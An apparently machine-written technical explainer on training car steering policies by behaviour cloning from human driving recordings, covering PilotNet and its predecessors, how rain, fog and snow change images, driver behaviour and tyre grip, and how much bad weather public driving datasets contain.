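# Learning to steer from human driving recordings: weather coverage, generalisation and safety claims

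## How a car learns to steer from recordings of human drivers

A steering policy is a function that turns sensor input, such as a camera image, into a steering command or a short path for a car to follow. In current systems the function is a neural network. One way to train it is behaviour cloning. People drive ordinary journeys while a computer records the camera images and the drivers' actions, and a training program then adjusts the network until its outputs are close to those actions. The longest-standing use of the method is lane keeping, or holding a car within its lane or on its road without choosing routes or handling junctions. Ordinary driving provides many examples, and nobody has to write rules for what a road looks like. However, the policy depends on which journeys the drivers made and what weather they had. If every recording comes from dry roads, the network has had no example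 of a road under snow, and engineers have to test it to find out how it steers there.

### From a camera frame to an error

PilotNet, a network that NVIDIA engineers in New Jersey first took onto public roads in 2016, is a simple example of the procedure. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a recording car with three cameras behind its windscreen. While a person drives, a computer stores the video and the steering angle, which it reads from the car's internal data network. The team converts the angle to 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so that the number does not depend on the car's geometry. They use the inverse because the radius of a straight path is infinite, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left turns (negative) and right turns (positive).

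A frame recorded on a right-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres has the label 1/200 = 0.005, which represents the driver's action. The network's first layer normalises the frame's pixel values. Five convolutional layers then pass small filters over the image to detect local patterns, such as the edge of the road, and three fully connected layers reduce the result to one number. If that number is 0.004, the error is 0.001 and the squared error is 0.000001. Back-propagation, the standard procedure, calculates how much each of the network's roughly 250,000 parameters contributed to the error, and the program adjusts them to make the squared error smaller. It repeats this process many times over the whole collection of frames.

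Engineers first choose which frames to train on. For PilotNet, they kept only footage where the driver was staying in a lane, sampled it at ten frames per second, and increased the share of frames showing curves, because most driving is nearly straight and would bias the network towards driving straight.

Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, who trained a car for the London company Wayve, write the behaviour cloning objective in its general form:

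minimise over θ:  Σᵢ L( π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

oᵢ is the i-th recorded observation, aᵢ is the action the human took, π is the policy, θ is its adjustable parameters, and L measures the distance between the policy's action and the human's. PilotNet uses the squared difference; the absolute difference is a common alternative. The choice matters when drivers acted differently in scenes that look alike, because squared error pulls the output towards the average of their actions, while absolute error pulls it towards the median. Squared error also gives much more weight to a single large error. At a junction where half the drivers turned left and half turned right, the average is to drive straight ahead. Hawke and colleagues therefore give their network a route command (left, right or straight on) as an extra input.

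The sum includes only recorded frames, so a kind of weather that fills one per cent of the frames contributes one per cent of the terms, unless the engineers reweight them. Weather that never occurs in the recordings contributes nothing, so minimising the sum does not directly constrain how the policy steers in that weather.

### Offline error and closed-loop tests

This kind of training is offline, meaning that the policy never controls the car while it learns. Whatever the network outputs for one frame, the next frame shows the road from where the human driver steered the car. The corresponding measure of quality is offline error, the difference between the policy's output and the human's recorded action, which engineers usually compute on recordings held back from training. Offline error is easy to compute and repeatable, but it does not show the consequences of a mistake, because the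 policy's mistakes never move the car.

In a closed-loop test the policy's own steering determines what its cameras show next, on a road or in a simulator. The PilotNet team built a simulator out of recorded video: it shifts each frame to approximate the view from wherever the network's steering would have put the car. When the virtual car strays more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts an intervention and puts the car back. On the road, an intervention is a moment when the safety driver takes over from the policy. The team charged six seconds to each simulated intervention and defined autonomy as

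autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 s / elapsed time in s) × 100%

so that ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%. In road tests they measured the share of time in which the car steered itself, leaving out lane changes and turns from one road to another. On a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands it came to about 98%. That sounds closer to finished than it was. If each takeover lasted the six seconds assumed in simulation, 98% works out at one takeover every five minutes.

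The car also drove 10 miles (16 km) of the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without any intervention. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a later account from the same group, reports that early versions averaged about 10 km between interventions on that road, calculated as the distance the policy drove divided by the number of interventions. If interventions occur at random, a car with that average will complete 16 km without one about one time in five, so the clean run is consistent with the average.

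Any such figure applies only to the roads and weather in which it was measured. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a developer intends a driving system to work, for instance motorways in daylight without snow. The recordings contain only the conditions the drivers met, so the domain can include heavy rain that hardly appears in the training data. PilotNet's first 72 hours of driving included clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather, by day and by night, but the 2016 paper does not give the hours for any of these conditions.

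### From ALVINN to PilotNet

In 1989, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* presented the Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a vehicle. Its network had one hidden layer of 29 units, took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser laser range image, and chose among 45 directions of travel. It drove a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. Pomerleau trained this version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, rather than recordings of human driving, because gathering real pictures under a wide enough variety of conditions was too difficult. Hawke and colleagues call ALVINN the first application of imitation learning to autonomous driving, which is true of the project but not of this version.

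Networks that learned by copying a human driver came soon afterwards. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) reported training a network in under five minutes while a person drove the van. Pomerleau gave a fuller description in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, by which time the network had been reduced to five hidden units and steered at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Each network learned one type of road, such as a dirt track, a bicycle path or a two-lane highway.

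In 2003 the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a six-month project called DAVE, in which a convolutional network steered a radio-controlled car half a metre long. DAVE averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. Bojarski and colleagues recall in their 2020 account that the robot also seemed to drive systematically towards the sun whenever the sun was low ahead, a weakness relevant to weather coverage.

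Two of DAVE's builders, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, later started PilotNet at NVIDIA, with far more data and computing power. PilotNet still depended on the conditions in its recordings. In December 2016 the team prepared a demonstration course in Las Vegas during a rainy spell and trained the car on recordings from the course itself. The car drove worse when the sky cleared, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the organisers changed the fencing and banners. Retraining with recordings of the new light and surroundings fixed both problems. By 2020 the best version, using a single camera, averaged about 500 km between interventions on highways.

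### Recoveries that nobody recorded

Pomerleau pointed out in 1989 that examples of accurate driving are not enough, and that the network also needs examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain very few frames of a car returning after drifting towards the verge. Once small errors carry the car off centre, the network has few examples to copy, and the errors can compound. Pomerleau created the missing views in software by shifting each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 cm, and altering the steering direction to match. Each original image therefore yielded fifteen examples, including the unshifted one.

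PilotNet gets some of these views from real cameras. The left and right cameras on the recording car film the road much as the centre camera would if the car stood further left or right in its lane. The training program pairs their images with a steering command that would bring the car back to the desired position and heading within two seconds. It creates the views for other shifts and all rotations by distorting the nearest camera's image. The rotations turned out to be necessary in an early trial on a small wheeled robot. Without them, the network kept to a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The team suspected that it could correct a sideways shift but not a wrong heading, and when they added rotated images, the robot stayed on the path.

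Maanpää, Taher and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions*, a Finnish study that went on to road tests, give the correction as an explicit formula:

corrected angle = recorded angle − w × displacement

Displacement is the distance from the lane centre in metres, and w sets how hard the car steers back. The paper uses w = 0.52, chosen after preliminary drives. The side cameras sat 39 cm from the centre one, so the correction is 0.52 × 0.39 = 0.203. On a straight road with the wheel at zero, one moment of driving yields three training examples, labelled 0 for the centre camera, −0.203 for one side and +0.203 for the other. The paper gives no unit for the formula, but it is probably radians, because 0.203 radians is 11.6 degrees of steering-wheel rotation, a believable correction, while 0.203 degrees would barely turn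 the car.

The engineers invented these recoveries rather than recording them from drivers. The formula for the label has no term for speed or grip, so the label is the same on dry asphalt as on ice. The images are also distorted, because PilotNet's method treats the ground as flat. This bends poles and trees by an amount that depends on the shift, and a network can learn to rely on the bending instead of the road. According to Bojarski and colleagues' 2020 account, driving suffered when the team combined such images with the driver's own path as the target. For the later PilotNet, the team kept the images from human driving but changed the target to the centre line of the lane, which human labellers mark on the video.

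Side cameras also add no variety in weather to the recordings, because all three cameras film the same road at the same moment, in the same light and rain.

### Production and research systems in 2025 and 2026

Training still starts with recorded human driving, but with far more of it. PilotNet used 72 hours, while *ReactBench-AD* (2026) reports 80,000 hours of multi-camera driving for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and roughly 115,000 for Alpamayo 2. The company comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot, gets recordings from its customers. Its release notes for *openpilot 0.10* put the fleet at 20,000 users in 2025. The networks have grown too. *LaWanle* (2026) reports that openpilot's large driving model has 382 million parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the first PilotNet.

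Early PilotNet output a steering angle, whereas many of these systems output a path. By 2020 PilotNet did too, producing a line of 100 points spaced one metre apart for a separate controller to follow. Bojarski and colleagues explain that where a real car goes depends on its dynamics, the slope of the road and the condition of the surface as well as the steering angle. In Alpamayo, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the last part of the network starts from random noise and refines it in steps into values for acceleration and curvature, which are converted into a future path. During training the program blends a recorded action a with noise ε, and the network learns to output the difference a − ε, so it still learns to imitate the recorded action. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that methods of this kind keep several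 feasible manoeuvres separate, which avoids the averaging that squared error produces at a junction.

The larger change comes after imitation, through reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions, receives a score for the results, and shifts towards actions that score better. Xu and colleagues describe imitation as a "policy bootstrapper" whose result is then refined by reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* argues for this step on the grounds that most training matches recorded data, whereas on the road a car's own steering affects the situations it faces next. NVIDIA's AlpaGym software therefore runs a model through repeated decisions in a simulator, where each decision alters what comes next. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise combines a model fine-tuned on the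 company's driving data with closed-loop simulation and reinforcement learning.

comma.ai has gone furthest from the 2016 recipe. For *openpilot 0.11*, released in 2026, it first trained a world model, a network that predicts the next video frames from past frames and a driving action, on 2.5 million minutes of video, or about 42,000 hours. It then trained a much smaller policy inside that learned simulator. The policy's own actions shape the frames it receives, and comma.ai adds noise to its steering so that it has to practise recovering, which takes over the job of the side cameras. Its targets are actions that the world model proposes, and since the world model learned from fleet recordings, human driving remains the source at one remove. The simulator can show the policy positions and speeds that no driver recorded. Its knowledge of snow or fog still has to come from the fleet's video,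 and the release notes do not break the 2.5 million minutes down by weather.

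## What weather changes: the image, the driver and the car's response

Snowfall changes the camera image, the line that drivers take along the road and the grip of the tyres. Engineers call such changes distribution shift, which means any difference between the conditions in the training recordings and those in which the policy drives. A remedy for one of these changes may do nothing for the others, so giving each its own notation helps. Let x be the sensor input at one moment, a the steering action, and x′ the input a moment later.

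- p(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs. It changes when fog or glare produces images that the recordings lack.
- p(a|x) describes what human drivers do, given an input. It changes when drivers choose a different position on the road.
- p(x′|x, a) describes the car's response, or what follows when the car carries out action a in situation x. It changes when the tyres slip.

Behaviour cloning fits a policy to p(a|x), using the inputs that p(x) happened to supply. The car's response appears nowhere in the training sum.

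*Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Kamali Iglie, 2025) makes a similar division for lane keeping in snow. It classes hidden markings and degraded sensor data as perception problems, and variable friction, tyre slip and actuation delays as control problems. It leaves out the human driver because its policies learn by trial and error in a simulator.

These changes are harder to separate in recorded data, because x contains only what the sensors measure. A driver also feels the car slide and may have heard a frost warning. Wet asphalt and clear ice can look almost the same to a camera, but a driver who knows the road is icy will steer more gently. The recordings then contain different actions for nearly identical images, and nothing in the images explains the difference.

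### Light, water and snow in front of the sensors

Dry asphalt is rough and scatters sunlight in all directions. A film of water fills the roughness and turns the road into a partial mirror. Flat water reflects about 2% of light from directly above, but about 35% of light from a sun 10 degrees above the horizon. If the car is driving towards that sun, the reflection appears about 7 metres ahead of a camera mounted 1.3 metres above the road, where a lane-keeping policy would normally find the nearest markings. Once the reflection pushes the pixels to their maximum value, paint and asphalt look identical in the image, and no later processing can separate them.

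A droplet on the lens or windscreen is too close to be in focus. It bends light from elsewhere in the scene into a blurred patch, which stays in one place in the image while the road moves past. Spray from a lorry's tyres forms a cloud that thickens and thins within seconds and hides the lane behind the lorry. *Rained Out*, from the American motoring association AAA, reports that production lane-keeping systems veered outside the lane markers 69% of the time in tests with simulated moderate to heavy rain.

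Fog droplets scatter light out of the line of sight and add grey light from the surroundings. The contrast of a lane marking therefore falls with its distance d:

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

C₀ is the contrast close up and β depends on how dense the fog is. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. With 100 metres of visibility, a marking 20 metres ahead keeps about 55% of its contrast and a marking 50 metres ahead about 22%. The far part of the road, which shows the next bend, fades first.

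Falling snowflakes near the lens appear as pale blobs or streaks that differ from frame to frame. Snow on the ground is harder to deal with, because it covers the lane markings and no image processing can recover them. Goberville, Kadav and Asher (2022) tested a leading commercial vision system in Kalamazoo, Michigan, in the winter of 2020–21, and report in *Tire Track Identification* that it detected lane lines with high confidence in fewer than 1% of frames. This figure does not predict how a steering policy would drive on the same roads, because a policy can learn to use verges, poles and trees as well as lane lines.

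Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of its own laser pulses, and the strength of the echo indicates how reflective the surface is. Darkness hardly affects it, but weather does. A pulse crosses fog twice, so in the example above an echo from 50 metres keeps only about 5% of its strength. Droplets near the sensor also return false echoes, as do snowflakes. On a wet road, much of the pulse reflects off the water away from the car. The echo comes back weak or not at all, so the measured reflectivity drops and the distance may be missing.

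Engineers choose how to represent a missing lidar echo in the network's input. Maanpää and colleagues describe each lidar pixel by three coordinates and a reflectance, and set all four to zero when there is no echo. The network has to learn that four zeros mean missing data rather than a black object at the sensor's own position.

Snow on the ground probably changes a lidar's distance readings less than its readings of reflected light. In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) tested driving policies on Estonian rally roads, using a lidar that outputs images of distance, echo intensity and ambient infrared light. They expected snow to add smooth surfaces to the distance image but leave it fairly similar to their snow-free recordings. They expected larger changes in the intensity and ambient light images, because snow reflects light differently from vegetation.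 Their lidar policies still drove noticeably worse on snow.

Even a small change in lidar data can matter when a system compares the data with a stored map. Aldibaja, Yanase and colleagues (2021) studied a system that finds its sideways position this way, normally to within 10–20 cm. In winter the error grew to between 0.4 and 3 metres, and 3 metres is most of the width of a lane. They attribute the larger error to the way snow and wet road surfaces appear in the lidar data.

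### How people drive in heavy rain and snow

In *Driver Performance and Behavior in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Ahmed, Ghasemzadeh and colleagues (2018) used recordings from SHRP2, a large American naturalistic driving study in which volunteers made their ordinary journeys in cars fitted with recording equipment. They matched trips in bad weather with trips by the same driver on the same route in clear weather. They measured lane keeping by the standard deviation of lane position, which is larger the more a car wanders from side to side.

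Their initial model covered 147 motorway trips in Florida and Washington State. Heavy rain multiplied the odds of a standard deviation above 50 cm by 3.8, which would raise a 20% chance to about 49%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 11.3, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A larger analysis divided 196 trips in rain and 392 in clear weather, by 141 drivers, into one-minute segments. With a stricter threshold of 20 cm, heavy rain multiplied the odds by 2.2. In light rain the odds were less than half those in clear weather, so drivers may more than compensate for it. In the model, the effect of rain can also vary with traffic, number of lanes and type of driver, so neither figure holds for every road.

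Drivers' lane position varied more in heavy rain, but their average position stayed much the same. In free-flowing traffic, when right of the lane centre, they averaged 15.4 cm from it in heavy rain and 17.7 cm in matched clear weather. When left of the centre, they averaged 16.7 and 17.6 cm. They also slowed from 101.6 to 93.7 km/h in heavy rain.

Software estimated the lane position from video, and Ahmed and colleagues describe its output in heavy rain as noisy but still reliable, so some of the apparent wandering could be measurement error. Yaw rate, the rate at which the car turns about its vertical axis, is a useful check because measuring it does not require visible markings. In seven trips that included both heavy rain and clear weather, it averaged about 1.0 degree per second in the rain and 0.6 in the clear. This suggests that much of the wandering is real, although the wet stretches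 may have had more bends.

Extra wandering around an unchanged average is a fairly mild problem for behaviour cloning, because training with squared error averages out most of the scatter if there are enough recordings. Wandering drivers also have to correct themselves, so heavy rain may supply some of the recoveries that recordings of careful driving lack.

Snow has a much larger effect on speed. Drivers were below the speed limit in 64% of the segments in snow, compared with 20% of the matched clear ones. For rain the shares were 47% and 25%, and for fog 32% and 18%. The response to snow also differed by place. Speeds fell by about 18% in New York and 9% in Pennsylvania, though Pennsylvania supplied only 7% of the snow segments. A policy trained on one region's drivers may therefore copy habits that drivers elsewhere do not share. The study provides little evidence on lane position in snow.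 It contains a single trip through a whiteout, in New York State, in which the driver averaged 35 km/h less than in clear weather and had difficulty staying in the lane.

The evidence on following distance in fog is mixed. *Driver Performance and Behavior in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2021), a later report from the same project, reviews simulator studies in which some drivers dropped back and others moved closer to keep the car ahead in view. In recordings of the second group, that car's tail lights would be the most visible guide to the road in many frames.

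In *Research on road management system to support automatic driving in winter*, a project report from Hokkaido University, Hagiwara (2023) explains that ordinary drivers on snow follow the wheel tracks left by earlier traffic. A lane-keeping system that holds the lane centre leaves those tracks, runs into the deeper snow beside them and becomes unstable. This would happen even if the system knew exactly where the lane was. In *Lateral Position of Vehicles on Road in Winter Conditions*, Takahashi, Shiraishi and Hagiwara (2023) measured the tracks in dashboard video and found that they lay towards the shoulder, more so in bends than on straights. They suggest that drivers are keeping away from oncoming traffic, and recommend that automated cars steer along tracks where the paved surface is exposed.

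Suppose that the tracks run 30 cm to the right of the lane centre. With the steering correction that Maanpää and colleagues use, a policy aiming for the lane centre would turn the wheel by 0.52 × 0.30 = 0.156, or about 9 degrees if the unit is radians, even though the car was where a local driver would have put it. The error comes from using the lane centre as the target. If the recordings come from snowy roads, side-camera images train the car to return to the driver's position, which here is in the tracks. The later PilotNet's target, the centre line, would lead the car out of them.

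In principle, one policy could learn both habits, since a road with wheel tracks looks different from a bare one. Goberville and colleagues labelled tyre tracks by hand in 1,500 snowy images and trained simple classifiers to find them. Their preferred model's predictions overlapped the hand-drawn labels by 83% on average. They chose images with visible tracks, so the result does not extend to fresh snow without tracks.

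### Grip, speed and understeer

The friction coefficient μ is the largest horizontal force that a tyre can exert on the road, divided by the load it carries. A car of mass m needs a sideways force of mv²/R to follow a bend of radius R at speed v, and the tyres can supply at most μmg, where g is 9.81 m/s². Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the car can follow the bend:

v = √(μgR)

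On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the maximum cornering speed is 28 m/s (about 101 km/h) for μ = 0.8, a typical value for dry asphalt. For μ = 0.2, a plausible value for packed snow, it is 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). Mass cancels out, so the maximum speed is the same for a heavier car. The formula assumes a level bend, even grip and no braking, which would use some of the available friction.

Drivers slow down on snow, but not by enough to offset the loss of grip. In heavy rain, the fall in speed from 101.6 to 93.7 km/h reduces the sideways force needed on a given bend by 15%. The 18% fall in speed in New York's snow reduces it by about a third, but a drop in the friction coefficient μ from 0.8 to 0.2 removes three quarters of the sideways force the tyres can provide. Motorway bends are gentle enough to leave some margin, but that margin is smaller on snow, even at the speeds drivers choose.

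Most cars understeer when they exceed the limit of grip, which means that the front tyres lose grip first and the car runs wide. Turning the steering wheel further does not help, because the front tyres are exerting all the sideways force they can. If a car enters the 100-metre bend at 60 km/h with μ = 0.2, the tightest curve it can follow has a radius of v²/(μg), or about 142 metres. It is 0.6 metres outside its intended line after 20 metres of travel, and 1.3 metres outside after 30 metres. The camera image at the start of the bend would have been the same at 50 km/h.

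Grip can also differ between the two sides of a car. The Government of Quebec's *Road conditions terminology* defines a partly snow-covered road as one where the tyres on one side are on snow and those on the other side are on a bare surface. A small sideways movement can then put a wheel on a different surface and change how the car responds to the policy's next command, which is another reason for the policy to stay in the wheel tracks.

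These changes directly affect a policy that outputs a steering-wheel angle. The recorded angle made the car follow the road given the tyres, speed and grip at that moment. On a slippery surface, the same angle can produce a wider curve, and the policy can react only once later images show the car drifting. PilotNet's 1/r label has the same problem because it comes from the steering angle, so it gives the curve the car would follow without unusual slip. Maanpää and colleagues pair each frame with the steering angle recorded 0.2 seconds later to compensate for computing and actuation delays, but this fixed offset cannot account for a car that takes longer to respond on snow.

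If the policy outputs a path, the separate controller can detect when the car turns less than planned and steer more, without any change to the policy. This works while the tyres have grip to spare. Beyond the limit of grip, no wheel angle will keep the car on the path, and a controller that keeps adding steering may cause a sudden swerve when grip returns. A path through the lane centre also still leads into the deep snow, as the equivalent series of wheel angles would.

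Aghdasian and colleagues represent an unreliable response by altering the policy's command during training:

executed action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × adversary's action

The adversary is a second network that learns to make the driving worse, and α sets its influence. If α is 0.2 and the adversary steers straight ahead, a steering command of 10 degrees becomes 8, an effect similar to mild understeer. The policy therefore trains with a car that does not respond exactly as commanded, which never happens when it only copies recorded actions.

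Reducing speed deals with the limit more directly. In road trials of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, Hagiwara reports that drivers took over more often as the road became more slippery and the bends tighter. From trials on bends with six participants, the project concluded that slowing the car in advance would reduce these takeovers. Many steering policies do not control speed. Tampuu and colleagues, for instance, set the car's speed to 80% of a human driver's speed at the same place in an earlier recording. If that recording was made on a dry day, the speed may be too high for snow, even with perfect steering.

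### Which change more images can address

More images can address a change in p(x) if the action paired with each image is still correct. Goberville and colleagues cite a network that finds the drivable part of the road, which scored 80% on snow-free images and 19% on snowy ones. A final model that used real and synthetic data reached 84%. What counts as road is the same with or without snow, so better coverage of its appearance was enough.

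Adding weather to a recording's images can make its steering labels wrong. An engineer who adds droplets or light fog to a dry recording can reasonably keep the original action, since the SHRP2 drivers held much the same average position even in heavy rain. But adding snow and wheel tracks while keeping the original action would teach the policy to drive out of the tracks. The correct action has to come from people driving on snow, or from someone who redraws the path. Correcting for a change in the car's response requires measurements of how the car moves and control over its speed, because images alone are not enough, even if they come from real snow.

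## Which weather the recordings contain, and how coverage is measured

If a policy has to learn the correct steering on snow from people who drove on snow, the amount of such driving in the recordings limits what it can learn. Coverage is the extent to which the recordings contain the conditions, and combinations of conditions, that the policy will encounter. Documentation for public driving datasets usually gives the hours and places, but often not how much of the driving was in rain, snow or fog. Several datasets that concentrate on bad weather do not include what the driver did.

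### Steering angles, paths and drivers

Datasets for behaviour cloning store the driver's action in different forms, and some include the steering-wheel angle. comma.ai's *comma2k19* has 33 hours of commuting on one 20 km stretch of Californian highway, along with all the data the car sent over its internal network. *LeRobot goes to driving school* (2025) announced L2D, a dataset from the company Yaak with more than 5,000 hours from 30 German cities. Yaak's own version of the post, under the same title, lists steering angle, pedals and gear among the signals read from the car. The Estonian rally-road recordings of Tampuu and colleagues and the Finnish recordings of Maanpää and colleagues also include the steering angle.

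Other datasets record the car's path. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents 100,000 dashcam clips of 40 seconds each, which tens of thousands of American drivers uploaded with satellite positions and motion-sensor readings. The dataset survey *Multi-modal Fusion Technology based on Vehicle Information* (2022) lists no data from the car's internal network for BDD100K. Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving, described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), gives the car's position four times a second. NVIDIA's card for its Physical AI Autonomous Vehicles dataset lists position, velocity, acceleration and the curvature of the path, but no steering angle.

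On a slippery road the two forms of label can disagree, because only the path includes any slip. A dataset with both labels would therefore show the slip even if nobody had noted that the road was icy. Paths from cheap sensors are less useful for this. Satellite positioning in a phone or dashcam is often off by a few metres, so it can show that a car went round a bend but not that it kept 30 cm to the right to stay in the wheel tracks.

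Some datasets also include driving by software. Waymo's mixes manual and autonomous driving. The card for *comma 1M*, a collection of one-minute segments from customers' cars, lists video and position files but no field that shows whether the customer or openpilot was steering. *PAVE* (2025), with more than 140 hours from production cars, labels every frame as human or autonomous driving, so users can exclude the autonomous frames. L2D includes learner drivers as well as experts, and an engineer may not want a policy to copy a learner driving on snow for the first time.

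### Eight datasets and their weather

The table covers eight datasets that pair sensor data with driving actions or paths. One of them, nuScenes, is a widely used set of 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. The hours for BDD100K and nuScenes come from *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026), and their weather and light shares come from *DriveDiTFit* (Tu, Ji and colleagues, 2024). The other rows use the datasets' own papers, cards and announcements.

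| Dataset | Amount | Places and seasons | Rain, snow and fog | Night | Driving action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 1,111 h | New York, San Francisco Bay Area and other US regions | rain 6.9%, snow 7.8%, fog 0.1% | 40.4% | path |
| comma2k19 | 33 h | 20 km of highway in California | not given | not given | steering |
| nuScenes | 5.6 h | Boston, Singapore | rain 21.9%, no snow, no fog listed | 11.6% | path; steering in a separate release |
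| Waymo end-to-end | 4,021 segments of 20 s | cities not named | not given | not given | path |
| NVIDIA Physical AI | 1,727 h | USA and 24 European countries; month given for each clip | all three present, shares not given | present, share not given | path and curvature |
| L2D | over 5,000 h | 30 German cities | labels for rain and snow, shares not given | labels for dawn, day and dusk only | steering |
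| Rally Estonia | about 15 h, over 500 km | rural Estonia; training data from May to October 2021 | some heavy rain; no snow in the training data | none | steering |
| Finnish set | 28 h, 1,590 km | southern Finland and western Lapland; September 2018 to May 2019 | 52% "winter conditions", not divided further | not given | steering |

The reported dataset sizes need some care. Waymo's 4,021 segments of 20 seconds come to 22 hours, although the paper gives about 12. NVIDIA's dataset had 310,895 clips at release, but a March 2026 card, *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, lists 306,152 clips and 1,700 hours. A large total can also include driving without images. The nuPlan dataset has about 1,200 hours of driving, but its makers released only 120 hours with full sensor data, according to *ReDrive* (2026).

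Only BDD100K and nuScenes have separate figures for rain and snow. NVIDIA's card lists clear weather, rain, snow and fog, and dry, wet and snowy or icy surfaces. For each clip, however, the fields it describes are the country, month, hour of day and vehicle type. Without the exact date and location, a user cannot look the clip up in a weather archive. 5,237 of the clips, or 29 hours, were recorded in Finland, which is slightly more than the whole dataset of Maanpää and colleagues. Some of those hours were probably on snow, but a user would have to examine the images to find out how many.

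NVIDIA can evidently sort its own recordings by weather. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes a private collection of 3.1 million clips, about 17,000 hours, which the company sampled to match a target mix of driving conditions, including fog and snow.

L2D has labels for precipitation and for snow, rain and clear weather, which makes it easier to search and lets users count the hours themselves. Its road surface label records only the material, as asphalt, cobbled or sett (squared paving stones), so it does not distinguish dry asphalt from icy asphalt.

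Waymo sorts each segment in its dataset into one of eleven categories, such as construction, cyclists or debris, none of which is for weather. Bad weather appears only in the search criteria, which include flooded roads and pedestrians obscured by weather. Waymo's software searched 6.4 million miles of driving and selected 6,888 miles, and reviewers kept about 30% of that. Because the mix depends on what Waymo searched for, counting the snowy segments would not show how often its cars encounter snow.

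Weather labels can be unreliable. The published weather shares for BDD100K add up to only 81%, and the remainder probably includes images tagged "undefined". When Yu and colleagues trained a network to assign the tags, its accuracy averaged between 50% and 60% across weather and scene types. Newer networks would probably do better, but anyone who uses one to fill in missing weather labels should first check its output against human labels, especially for rare weather.

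### Datasets made for bad weather

Some research groups have recorded bad weather on purpose. According to *SUSTechGAN* (2024), the ACDC dataset has 1,000 images each in fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 at night, all recorded over several days in Switzerland. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) found only 13 foggy images in BDD100K's validation set of 10,000, too few for a representative test. Researchers use ACDC to train and test networks that recognise objects and road surfaces, but separate images without the driver's actions cannot serve as examples for behaviour cloning.

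Alam and colleagues list two Canadian datasets with longer recordings. Boreas covers more than 350 km on a repeated route in Toronto, in different seasons and weather. CADC is a winter dataset from the Waterloo region with eight cameras and about 7,000 annotated frames. Neither was designed for copying a driver's steering, but if a dataset contains accurate positions, an engineer can calculate the car's path and use that as the label instead of the steering.

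*Finnish Winter Driving Dataset* (Alamikkotervo, Pirhonen and colleagues, 2025) has the necessary positions but is small, with 1,000 samples from the countryside and the suburbs. It includes images, lidar scans, hand-drawn road outlines, and a file of positions and headings recorded ten times per second, but no steering angles. It is separate from the 28-hour Finnish set in the table.

### Why ordinary driving contains so little bad weather

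Fog and heavy snowfall are rare in most places where people record driving. *Where, What, Why* (2025) reports 66.66% sunny weather, 12.26% rain, 0.36% snow and 0.11% fog in a dataset on where drivers look. These shares depend heavily on location. Tu and colleagues report 0.6% rain in Waymo's older perception dataset, which comes from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. For Zenseact's dataset, from 14 European countries, they report 15.7% rain, 2.0% snow and 2.1% fog.

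People also drive less in dangerous weather. They postpone journeys, work from home or take a train. Research teams have further reasons to cancel a drive, since a crash would put the crew at risk and could destroy an expensive car. Let f be the fraction of hours with a certain kind of weather, and r the amount of recording per hour in that weather compared with other weather. Its share of the recordings is then

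share = f·r / (f·r + 1 − f)

If snow falls during 4% of hours and drivers make half as many journeys in it, snow's share of the recordings is 2%. If a test team instead goes out in only one snowfall in ten, but drives normally in other weather, the share is 0.4%. These figures are illustrative, but the formula shows that cancelled drives can affect the share more than the climate does.

Slower driving has the opposite effect. In the SHRP2 recordings, speeds in New York State fell by about 18% in snow, so each kilometre took 22% longer and would have produced 22% more frames. Measuring snow by its share of hours therefore overstates how many kilometres of snowy road the recordings contain.

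Project schedules and quality checks further reduce the bad weather in the recordings. Tampuu and colleagues recorded their training data between May and October, so it is unlikely to contain much snow. Cityscapes, a German dataset for recognising street scenes, was recorded in spring, summer and autumn, but not in adverse weather. Maanpää and colleagues set out to include difficult conditions, but report that snowfall and rain significantly reduced the quality of some of their data. A team that automatically discards frames with blocked lenses or weak lidar echoes will lose many of the frames it records in heavy snow.

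### Share of frames

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of frames with a given weather label. It requires one label per frame or clip, and it equals the weight that weather has in the training loss when every frame counts equally.

A dataset with a smaller share of winter driving can contain more hours of it. About 7.8% of BDD100K is snowy, while 52% of the Finnish set is in winter conditions. If the shares of tagged images hold for whole clips, BDD100K has about 87 hours of snow and the Finnish set has about 15 hours of winter conditions. Alam and colleagues' own dataset, CROWD, has 36,204 hours of dashcam video from YouTube, with manual labels for day or night and vehicle type but none for weather.

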